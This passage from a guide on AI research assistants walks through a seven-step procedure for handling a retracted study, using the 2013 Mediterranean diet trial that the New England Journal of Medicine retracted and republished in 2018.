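Suppose a user asks whether a Mediterranean diet prevents heart attacks and strokes, and the first search returns the 2013 trial that the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted and republished in 2018. The procedure below combines several of the methods above and requires one extra search, some look-ups and a few more pages for the model to read.

1. **Identify the original claim and its source.** The assistant records what the trial found, who took part, the date and the DOI. It does this for the trial itself, even if the search found only a news story about it.
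2. **Look up the status.** Software checks the DOI in up-to-date retraction data, then checks the title in case the notice has a different DOI. Here it finds a retraction. If it found nothing, the assistant could say only that it had found no retraction as of that day.
3. **Search for later statements.** The second query combines the trial's title with "retraction", "correction" and "reanalysis". It should find the notice, the republished paper and any published criticism.
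4. **Open the pages and classify them.** The notice reports that the researchers hadn't randomised all the participants properly. The republished analysis reaches much the same conclusion, so this is a retraction with a replacement. A critical letter would be a rebuttal, and a new trial would be further evidence to weigh.
5. **Give the model labelled text.** Software puts the date and status at the top of each document, in the text itself. The model uses the republished paper for the result and the original only to explain what happened.
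6. **Check the draft.** Software looks up every paper that the draft cites. The model then removes or rewrites any advice that depends only on the withdrawn analysis, including advice taken from older reviews.
7. **State the present status near the top.** The answer could say that the evidence still suggests a benefit, that the journal retracted the 2013 report over flawed randomisation, and that the corrected 2018 analysis found a similar benefit but supports a more cautious conclusion about cause and effect. It should link to the 2018 paper and give the date of the status check.
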